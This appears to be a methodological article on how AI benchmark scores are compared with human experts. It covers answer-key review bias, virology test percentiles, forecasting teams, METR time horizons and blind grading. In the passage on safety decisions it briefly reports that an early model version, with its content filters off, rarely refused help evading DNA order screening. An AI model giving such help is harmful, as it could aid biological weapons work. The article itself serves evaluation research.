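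Some of that increase may not reflect better answers. Reviewers saw several leading models' answers to each question before deciding whether it was sound, and models also proposed some of the corrections. A reviewer who is unsure may accept an answer that several models agree on. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, but a Qwen model gained about as much as its competitors. The bias more likely favours AI models in general, which would have little effect on their ranking but could seriously distort a comparison with people.

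### When the model was right

The model is sometimes right when the experts are wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them. Several of those 49 at first seemed to be failures, but when the researchers went back to the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Astra's answer was correct in every such case.

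Each uncorrected error would have lowered Astra's score by 2 percentage points, so scoring with the original key would have obscured how close the model was to a perfect score. Astra failed only one problem, which no other model solved either. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and it relied partly on a play on words.

The study's answers are numbers too long to guess. If a specialist and a model separately arrive at the same number, both are probably right, unless they used the same faulty formula. Checking mainly the problems where Astra disagreed with the key was therefore less risky than it would be with four-option questions, where people and models can easily pick the same wrong answer. But the specialists sometimes used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the key was not entirely independent of AI.

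The researchers also made the answer key more flexible after the tests. Two problems did not fully specify their conventions, such as how to define a quantity, so the researchers accepted the choices they had seen models make. This is reasonable for the models in the study, but a later model could be marked wrong for a different, equally valid choice.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best models now match world experts at such calculations. No group of physicists took the test, so the study has no human baseline in the usual sense. The comparison is based on the researchers' estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less.

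### Settling disputes without favouring the AI

Checking an answer key only on the questions that the model got "wrong" can make the model look better than people who are equally good.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, ten have a wrong answer key. A model and a group of experts each answer 72 of the other 90 correctly. On the ten flawed questions, each gives the true answer to five and the key's wrong answer to the other five, independently of each other. Both therefore score 77%, whether graded against the true answers or the key. Reviewers then check only the questions on which the model disagreed with the key.

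| | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 77% | 77% |
| After reviewing only the model's "errors" | 82% | 77% |
| After correcting every wrong key | 77% | 77% |

The model gains five points for its correct answers and keeps the five it got for giving the same wrong answers as the author. The experts gain about as many points as they lose. The review therefore creates a 5-point lead for the model, even though the reviewers made no mistakes.

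Checks of this kind are common. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models on statistics exams, re-examined only the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam. This method could not find a wrong key that matched most models' answers.

A fairer review would work like this:

1. Check every question on which either the model or most of the human participants disagreed with the key, along with a random sample of undisputed questions.
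2. Recruit reviewers who neither wrote the questions nor took the test.
3. Have them solve each question before they see any proposed answer. Then show them the candidate answers in random order, without revealing which came from the key, a person or a model.
4. Decide in advance how much agreement it takes to change the key. If the reviewers can't agree, drop the question for everyone.
5. Score all the people and models again, and publish the results under both the old and the new key.

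In step 3, undisputed questions need a second answer that is plausible but wrong. Otherwise, reviewers could identify the disputed questions because only those would have two answers.

AI can help find suspicious questions, as long as people make the decision. Epoch AI used this approach for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that by June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. If a tested model also does the flagging, it will tend to miss the errors it shares with the answer key, so the random sample is still necessary.

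If reviewers find no errors in *n* randomly chosen questions, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. In *VeRA* (2026), which generates variants of existing mathematics problems, experts found no errors in 209 variants, which puts the rate below 1.4%. Several variants came from the same template and could share an error. Counting each template once raises the limit to 2.0%.

The value of a clean sample depends on how it was reviewed. For *MisleadQA* (2026), annotators checked 150 questions, disputed or not, and passed 149. But they could see the official answers and were told to assume that the source facts were correct, so they were checking how the questions were constructed, not whether the answer key was true.

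If the sample contains errors, reviewers should extend the check. Four errors in a sample of 100 from 400 undisputed questions suggest about 12 more among the 300 unchecked ones. In a close comparison between people and a model, 12 wrong answer keys could easily determine which scores higher.

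## Outscoring a share of the experts: the Virology Capabilities Test

Evaluators can also compare a model with people by reporting a percentile. In April 2025, the Virology Capabilities Test paper reported that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists it was compared with. A percentile is easier to picture than a gap between two averages, but it depends on how much the experts differ, which is hard to measure when each of them answers only a few questions.

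SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with researchers from MIT and a Brazilian university, according to TIME. It tests whether someone can work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment with viruses. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 virologists helped create its 322 multiple-choice questions, many of which include images. Virologists also reviewed the questions, and the developers left out openly hazardous material.

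To get a question right, a test-taker has to select every correct option. If a question has five options, someone who ticks them at random will get it right about 3% of the time, so low scores can still reflect real knowledge.

The virologists answered only questions in areas they had named as their expertise, and they could use the internet. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives their average score as 22.1% and o3's as 43.8%. The averages cover different questions because o3 answered the whole test. The 94% figure doesn't have this problem because it comes from comparing o3 with each virologist on that virologist's questions.

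Models have improved considerably since then:

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own fields (2025) | 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.6% |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, before release (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, before release (autumn 2026) | about 61% |

The last figure comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model also scored about 61% on an updated version of the test that is harder to pass by exploiting shortcuts. Both scores exclude questions the model refused to answer. This makes little difference if refusals are rare, but on a related test of human pathogens, SecureBio ranked Claude Opus 4 above GPT-5.5 even though Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the questions. The questions Opus 4 answered may have been easier than those it refused.

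SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points. A range this narrow can only reflect variation across repeated runs of the same test. With 322 questions, the choice of questions could add a standard error of up to 2.8 points.

### How certain is 94%?

The percentile is an estimate from a sample of experts. If it means the model outscored 34 of 36 virologists, for example, the 95% interval for the share of similar virologists it would outscore runs from about 82% to 98%.

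That interval assumes that the virologists are a random sample of their profession and that the 36 comparisons are independent. The comparisons are not fully independent, because the model's luck with the questions affects all of them. The same problem arose when the mammogram program was compared with nine radiologists.

GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who took the VCT, which put it in the "100th percentile", but other virologists could still score higher. If a model outscores 36 randomly chosen experts, up to about 8% of the profession could still be better than it, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies when a model makes no errors on a sample of questions.

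### Separating luck from skill

World Class Bio, another SecureBio test, has an extreme example of a noisy human score. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. If answers are marked only right or wrong, an expert who can answer a quarter of such questions has a 6% chance of scoring 100% on two of them.

Asking more questions reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose 36 virologists answer 20 questions each. The score of a virologist whose true accuracy is 22% has a standard error of about 9 points, so luck widens the spread of scores, as it did for radiologists who saw few cancers.

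A random-effects model treats each expert's true score as a draw from a population and estimates how much of the measured spread is luck. Suppose the 36 measured scores have an average of 22% and a standard deviation of 12 points. A simple version of the calculation has three steps:

1. Square the standard deviation to get the measured variance: 0.12² = 0.0144.
2. Estimate the part due to luck. For an expert with a score *p* on *n* questions, this is *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1). The average over the 36 experts is about 0.0083.
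3. Subtract the second number from the first. The result is 0.0061, which corresponds to a true standard deviation of 7.8 points.

More than half of the measured variance was luck. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, this changes the percentiles as follows:

| Model's true score | Measured expert scores below it | True expert scores below it |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 25% | 15% |
| 22% | 50% | 50% |
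| 30% | 75% | 85% |
| 44% | 97% | 99.8% |

Noise pulls percentiles towards 50%, so it makes a weak model look better and a strong model look worse. The effect is larger if the model's score comes from the same 20 questions as each expert's, because the model's score is then noisy too. In such a comparison, a model with a true score of 44% would outscore only about 91% of the experts, assuming the noise in its score is independent of the noise in theirs. The VCT's figure of 94% may therefore understate the share of virologists who are worse than o3 at answering these questions.

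The simple version ignores the fact that some experts get harder questions than others. A fuller model estimates both effects from the individual answers:

log-odds of a correct answer = average + expert's ability + question's easiness.

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. The experts' abilities and the questions' easiness each follow a bell curve, and software estimates the width of each curve. The AI system gets an ability score on the same scale, and its percentile is the share of the experts' curve below that score. An expert who answered only two questions has very little influence on the result.

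A sample of 36 experts is too small to show whether one virologist in 100 is far better than the bell curve predicts, so the correction is trustworthy for a claim such as "better than most experts" but much less so for "better than 99.8%". It also measures each virologist's ability only within their own specialism.

### The mean expert, most experts and the best expert

Scoring better than the average expert is different from scoring better than most experts. If five experts score 5, 10, 15, 20 and 60%, their mean is 22% and their median is 15%. A model that scores 18% beats three of the five but is below the mean. On very hard tests, a few outstanding people can easily raise the mean in this way.

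"Better than the best expert" is the least stable of the three claims because the best score depends on how many people took the test. With the same invented population of virologists, the typical results are:

| Virologists tested | Best true score | Best measured score on 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 40% |
| 36 | 39% | 47% |
| 100 | 42% | 52% |

A model with a true score of 44% is probably better than the best of 36 virologists, but it would probably score below the top scorer among them, whose result is partly luck. An expert who scored 47% would average only about 33% on 20 new questions. A developer could make it easier to claim that a model beats every expert by testing fewer people, or harder by giving each person fewer questions.

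The mean is much steadier, with a standard error of 2 points from the choice of experts in this example. It is the best basis for a claim about typical experts, while a percentile with an interval shows what share of experts the model outperforms. A claim about the best expert needs a larger panel, and the top scorers should answer a second set of questions to show how much of their lead was luck.

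### Ten forecasters against ten bots

The human baseline can also be a group's combined answers. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026. A year earlier, they had led by 20 points.

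The p-value for the 0.26-point lead is 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −6 to +6.5 points. The result is a statistical tie, but either team could be ahead by several points. The test treats both teams as fixed, so the result does not extend to professional forecasters and bots in general.

Individually, the professionals did better than the tie suggests. Four of the ten outscored every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places. A team's score can hide differences like these, because combining forecasts helps some teams more than others.

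To see why combining helps, suppose three people forecast an event that then happens. They gave it a 90%, 60% and 30% chance. One way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, so that lower is better:

| Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.49 |
| Average of the three errors | 0.22 |
| Error of the average forecast (60%) | 0.16 |

The group's forecast has a smaller error than its members have on average. The difference of 0.06 is the variance of the three forecasts, so with this scoring rule the average forecast can never do worse than the members do on average. Here it does much worse than the best member.

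Averaging forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel out. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten people cuts the variance of the error by 45%, and adding more people can never cut it by more than half. Weaker members can also reduce accuracy by more than averaging improves it. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, although the ten best bots almost matched them.

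Groups can also vote on questions with fixed answers. If five people each independently have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right 84% of the time, but if that chance falls to 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. On a VCT question, there are many ways to select the wrong options, so the right answer can be the most common one even when most virologists get it wrong. This would happen if 22% gave the right answer and the rest were spread evenly over a dozen wrong ones. A panel of virologists might therefore score well above 22%, unless many of them make the same mistake.

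A group baseline is appropriate when a team would normally do the work, or when the AI system combines several models. It's a demanding comparison for a single model, because matching a group's median is a stronger result than matching a typical member. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected to comparing one model's forecast with the median of a whole crowd. The institute has since concluded, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the gap has probably closed.

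### What developers should report

McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, STREAM, sets a minimum for each item and a higher level for full credit. For human baselines, it asks for the following:

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How they were recruited, and any likely bias |
| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the mean | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and differences from the AI's test |
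| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How participants were motivated, and how long they actually took |
| No human baseline | The reason, and another point of comparison | Details that support the reason and the comparison |

Developers have to put this information in their own report even if the benchmark's creators have published it elsewhere. Otherwise readers may miss that the people and the model took different tests. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if developers compare a new model only with older ones, each comparison can look reassuring while the absolute level of danger rises.

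Early reports fell well short of the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

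Google used a version of SecureBio's virology questions in which each question has one correct option. Guessing correctly is easier in that format, so the virologists' 22.1% is not a valid baseline for it. The set of questions can vary too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. It also gives the full test's length as 279 questions instead of 322.

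Human scores also need error bars. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a Meta model as roughly equal to human experts on a molecular biology test, and gives the experts' median as 33.0%, plus or minus 0.0. Each expert answered only the questions relevant to their field, so a different group of experts would almost certainly have had a different median.

Official guidance gives less detail about human participants. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published *Best Practice*, its advice for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* recommends human baselines where evaluators want to compare AI with an alternative, because a score of 10% could be strong or poor depending on the test. It says the baselines "should themselves be statistically robust", but doesn't explain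 how many people that takes. Its scope excludes interpreting results, assessments that require experts, and uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers uplift studies.

### Baselines in safety decisions

AI developers use human skill to define how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached the first but not the second.

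These thresholds require different human baselines. The first depends on how much the model adds to what a beginner can do with the internet, which an uplift study measures directly. For the second, the model should be compared with the best experts, so beating the average virologist is not enough. The VCT measures knowledge relevant to both, but a high score does not show that anyone could use the model to carry out an attack.

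A weak human baseline makes a model look more capable. This helps the developer in a product announcement, but in a safety test it overstates the risk and may lead to unnecessary restrictions. A developer who wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a strong baseline in safety tests, because it makes the model look less dangerous.

Suppose beginners score 5% on a test, experts score 22% and a model scores 15%. A beginner who follows the model's advice could get three times as many answers right, so scoring below experts is poor evidence that a model is safe to give to beginners. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a model that scores below science undergraduates probably lacks the dangerous skill being tested, and one that scores above them needs more tests.

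The choice of statistical test also matters. The invented virologists have a mean score of 22% and a standard deviation of 12 points. With only six of them, and ignoring the uncertainty from the questions, the margin of error is 12.6 points, so a model that scores 34% is not significantly better than the experts. A developer could present this result as reassuring, and testing fewer people makes such a result easier to get.

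It is safer to assume that the model matches the experts unless the data show otherwise, much as a non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the new system is worse. To pass, the model would have to score below about 9% with six virologists, or below about 18% with 36. This gives the developer of a model that really is weaker than the experts a reason to test more experts.

On many tests, comparing models with experts no longer distinguishes new models from one another. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI found that models had quickly passed the expert baselines on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. SecureBio's most important finding about GPT-6.2 Astra concerned safeguards. With OpenAI's separate content filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests in a test of evading DNA order screening. OpenAI then supplied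 a version that refused all of them.

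## Few attempts per task: METR's software baselines and TasteVal

A realistic programming or research task can take an expert days, while a multiple-choice question may take minutes. No expert can attempt every task that long, and evaluators often can't afford more than one to three people for each. With so few attempts, it is hard to tell whether a task took a long time because it was difficult or because the person was slow.

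The best-known baseline of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average.

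| Tasks | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| 66 short tasks, lasting seconds | 249 | 236 |
| 103 longer tasks, from about a minute to 30 hours | 558 | 286 |

Almost all the hours went into the longer tasks, which took about 4.5 hours per attempt. At that rate, one person would need nearly 12 working weeks to try all 103 of them. A fully crossed design with ten people would take about 4,700 hours, almost twice what METR used in total. Instead, METR had different people attempt different tasks, which gave human times for 148 of the 169 tasks. Researchers estimated the times for the other 21.

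### From human times to a time horizon

METR uses these times to express a model's ability as a "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. The model usually works much faster than the person.

To get a task's length *t*, Kwa and colleagues take the geometric mean of the successful human times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and software fits the curve

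chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, a model would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months.

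The horizon also depends on who is timed. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than expected from the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of work for a skilled newcomer to the code, and someone who knows the code might finish the same task in minutes.

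### People who do not finish

Nearly half the attempts on the longer tasks failed, and Kwa and colleagues left the failed attempts out when calculating task lengths. They argue that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. The pay scheme made such failures more likely, because contractors could earn more by guessing or giving up early and moving on to another task.

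Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up. If a model solves half of the tasks labelled "three hours" but those tasks really take four, its horizon is reported as three hours when it should be four. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded.

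Suppose five people attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Three finish, after 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two are still working when time runs out. We know only that those two would have needed more than eight hours.

| Treatment of the two unfinished attempts | Task length |
|---|---|
| Drop them and take the geometric mean | 2.9 hours |
| Count them as exactly 8 hours and take the geometric mean | 4.3 hours |
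| Count them as "longer than 8 hours" and take the middle person's time | 4.0 hours |
| Count them as "longer than 8 hours" and fit a bell curve to the logarithms of the times | 5.4 hours |

The second row is a poor compromise because the time it uses for the two people who did not finish is certainly too short. The third does not assume how long they would have taken, but it works only if more than half the people finish. The fourth uses all the information but assumes a shape for the curve, and five people are too few to test that assumption.

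The last two kinds of method belong to survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They work best when a time limit stops people. Someone who quits because they are stuck would probably have needed longer than the others still working at that point, so the estimate remains too short. Someone who lacks the right skills might never finish, so their attempt is weak evidence of how long a qualified person needs. Evaluators should therefore record why each person stopped.

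METR (2026) agrees, in a note on the method's limitations, that survival analysis would lengthen the measured times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the outside analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes sense because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor does not change their doubling time.

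Failures matter even more when researchers estimate a time horizon for the people themselves. When Kwa and colleagues scored the human attempts the same way as the models' attempts, the people had a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. By that measure, o3 already had a longer horizon than the people did. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because so many of the failures seemed to result from the pay scheme.

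### How noisy the human times are

METR later checked how far one person's time can be from a task's "true" length, meaning the geometric mean for many such people. It compared successful attempts at the same task, and researchers' advance estimates with the times people then achieved. METR (2026) concluded that 80% of single attempts are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. METR's noise figures also imply how much extra people help:

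| Source of the task's length | 80% of lengths are within a factor of |
|---|---|
| A researcher's estimate | 3.8 |
| One successful attempt | 2.7 |
| Three successful attempts | 1.8 |
| Five successful attempts | 1.6 |

This noise makes the best models look better. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are there because the person was unusually slow or the estimate was too high, so a model that solves an "eight-hour" task may really have solved a four-hour one. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7.6 hours. METR stresses that the true effect on the best models could be anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

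The noise correction and the correction for failed attempts are similar in size but go in opposite directions. We can't simply combine them because they come from separate analyses, but they show that a single horizon figure isn't reliable to the nearest hour. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

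METR has changed its task collection more than its treatment of human times. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks to 228, including 31 of eight hours or more, but people had timed only five of those 31. A follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), adjusted task lengths for the share of people who succeeded, where that share was known. METR's main method, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still used only successful attempts in 2026. Where no reliable human times existed, it used experts' estimates or times from quality checks. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

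In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original collection. As models improve, human baselines therefore depend more on estimates and less on people who did the tasks.

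### The best of a few experts

Another way to handle unfinished attempts is to give everyone the same resources and compare the quality of their results. Kwa and colleagues did this for a few research-engineering tasks. People had eight hours to get the best score they could, and a model succeeded if it matched the average score of those who had worked for seven to nine hours.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a similar design to test how well models choose and interpret experiments in AI research. On each of eight tasks, a person or model proposes experiments and a separate coding agent runs them, so that programming skill matters less. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

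Twenty-four researchers with experience related to the tasks made one attempt each. Every task had at least two people, and three on average. The median attempt took 67 hours of human work, and the average cost was $9,123, compared with $282 for the best model. The time and cost probably explain why there weren't more attempts.

The expert baseline is the *best* human attempt at each task. As with the virologists, the best score tends to rise with the number of people. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two people is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85 and the best of five 1.16.

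Suppose experts average 50 points on a task and a model averages 55, each with a standard deviation of 10:

| Attempts on each side | Expected best expert | Expected best model run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 60.6 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| 5 | 61.6 | 66.6 |

The model is 5 points better in every row. But if the evaluators compare the model's average of 55 with the best expert's score, the model will seem about level with the best of two experts and clearly worse than the best of five. Conversely, comparing the model's best run with the average person would favor the model just as much. The comparison is fair only if both sides get the same number of attempts.

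TasteVal gave each model six runs per task and averaged them, which puts the models at a disadvantage. Even so, Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the expert baseline to reach the same score (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Its lead over a typical expert was probably larger.

The main measure also favours the experts because, for each score, it uses the least computing that any of them needed to reach it on that task. If one researcher starts quickly and another finishes with the best result, the combined record is better than either person's. The estimate for Opus 5.5 is indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compare that model with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and then convert the result to the human scale.

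Even when both sides get the same number of attempts, comparing their best of three can give a different result from comparing their averages. If the model's runs in the example had a standard deviation of only 4 points, its best of three would average 58.4 and the experts' 58.5, so its lead would vanish. Taking the best favors the side whose scores vary more. That comparison is right for an employer who would pay three people to do the same job and keep the best result. Otherwise, the average is more relevant.

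If the same score is used both to choose the best attempt and to report the result, the result also partly reflects luck, as with the experts whose answers helped select the GPQA questions. When Jaffe and Sherburn tested the best of several model runs, they avoided this by choosing the run based on its score on one set of data and reporting its score on another.

Researchers who have only a best-of-three baseline can still calculate an average if they publish every attempt. With three people on each of eight tasks, they can pool all 24 attempts to estimate the typical spread among people on the same task, though three people are far too few to estimate it for any one task.

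### Linking people who did different tasks

Overlapping assignments make it possible to separate task difficulty from personal skill even if nobody attempts everything. Suppose Clara and David each do two of three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 2 hours | 4 hours | |
| David | | 2 hours | 3 hours |

David needed half as long as Clara on the task they share, so at Clara's pace, Task 3 would take about six hours, three times as long as Task 1. The raw times, which don't adjust for this difference in speed, make Task 3 seem only 1.5 times as long.

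A statistical model does the same for many people at once:

log(time) = task's length + person's slowness + noise.

This resembles the model that separated virologists' abilities from the difficulty of their questions, but it can also include unfinished attempts by recording their completion times as longer than *t*.

One shared task is a weak basis for comparison, because David may have had a good day or known that kind of problem. Evaluators could give everyone the same two or three short tasks in addition to their long ones, although people who are fast on short tasks may not be fast on long ones. If nothing links two groups and one takes twice as long as the other, it may have harder tasks or slower people. Random assignment helps, as in a split-plot design, because it makes large groups similar on average.

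The confidence interval should allow for different samples of both people and tasks. Ordinary bootstrapping of people can leave some tasks with no attempts, so a better method for sparse data gives every person and every task a random weight. Each attempt's weight is then proportional to its person's weight times its task's weight. The analyst refits the model with new weights about a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This interval tends to be somewhat too wide, which is safer than treating the human times as exact.

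Kwa and colleagues resampled tasks and model runs, but not people. Each task's human time depends partly on luck, so resampling tasks still captures some of that luck. When ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in the human times, the intervals widened by only 14%. TasteVal's intervals also keep the expert results fixed, but each researcher worked on only one task, so varying the tasks captures most of the luck in who attempted them. TasteVal has only eight tasks, however, so its intervals are rough.

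Resampling tasks does not account for errors that all tasks share. If METR's contractors were generally slower than others in their profession, METR would overestimate the length of every task. ErnestScribbler calculated that a shared error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

### One person per task

If only one person attempts each task and each person does only one task, a time of six hours could mean a hard task, a slow expert or a bad day, and no calculation can separate these. The data also can't show how much experts differ, so they can't support a claim that a model outperforms most of them. If the person fails, we don't know whether anyone else would have succeeded.

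Evaluators can still estimate the average across many tasks. If they assign people to tasks at random, differences between fast and slow people roughly cancel out, and the variation between tasks gives a valid confidence interval for the average gap between people and a model. A hundred tasks with one person each can therefore support a claim about experts' average performance on such tasks, but not about any particular task or expert.

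That argument fails if evaluators give the hardest tasks to the strongest people. Suppose the true horizon rises from one hour to eight in 21 months, which is three doublings, or one every seven months. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the eight-hour tasks would appear to take four hours. The horizon would seem to have doubled only twice, or once every 10.5 months. METR tried to match people to suitable tasks, so its data could contain this bias. ErnestScribbler could not test for it with the public data and has asked METR for the data needed.

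## Experts as judges: blind grading of AI and human work

Evaluators can score a computer program by running tests on it, but a legal memo or a review of a scientific paper has no such test, so they ask experts to judge it. People then write the work that AI output is compared with, and they also judge both. The judges can disagree, and they may treat work differently if they know it came from AI.

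### 45 scientists and 2,960 criticisms

Researchers have mostly tested AI reviewers of scientific papers by checking whether they accept and reject the same papers as people do. This is a weak test because people's decisions vary a lot. The AI conference NeurIPS twice sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

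Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, judged individual criticisms instead. They took 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, and up to three of the published human reviews of each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same early manuscripts. The models could read the papers' code and search the web, but the researchers blocked the publishers' sites to keep the models from finding the human reviews.

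Forty-five scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours judging the resulting 2,960 criticisms. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of the correct ones on a three-level scale and, for those that were at least marginally significant, decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human review of each paper.

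| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 led the best human by 11.6 points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 20.3. The other two models did not differ significantly from the best human.

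This is a demanding baseline, since it uses the best of up to three people on each paper. But the measure favours the AI reviewers, which were told to raise only significant issues, and at most five. Human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average, including small corrections that an author would still want. The published counts imply that an average of about 5.0 of the best human's criticisms per paper passed all three tests, compared with 2.4 of GPT-5.2's, although a few very long reviews raise the human figure. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human on 48.6% of papers.

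The same scientist judged all the reviews of a paper, so differences in strictness between judges largely cancel out when AI and human reviews are compared. Bias for or against AI would not cancel out, and the scientists could tell which reviews were AI-written because their forms labelled them "AI Reviewer 1", "2" and "3". The format would have revealed them even without the labels, because each AI criticism had a claim followed by quotations and comments, while people wrote ordinary paragraphs. A scientist who distrusts AI may look harder for its mistakes, and one who is impressed by it may overlook them. The direction of any bias is unknown, and judging more papers would not remove it.

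### GDPval's unlabelled work

In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experts grade work without being told who produced it (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and a task takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation received the request and background files and ranked two or more unlabelled results.

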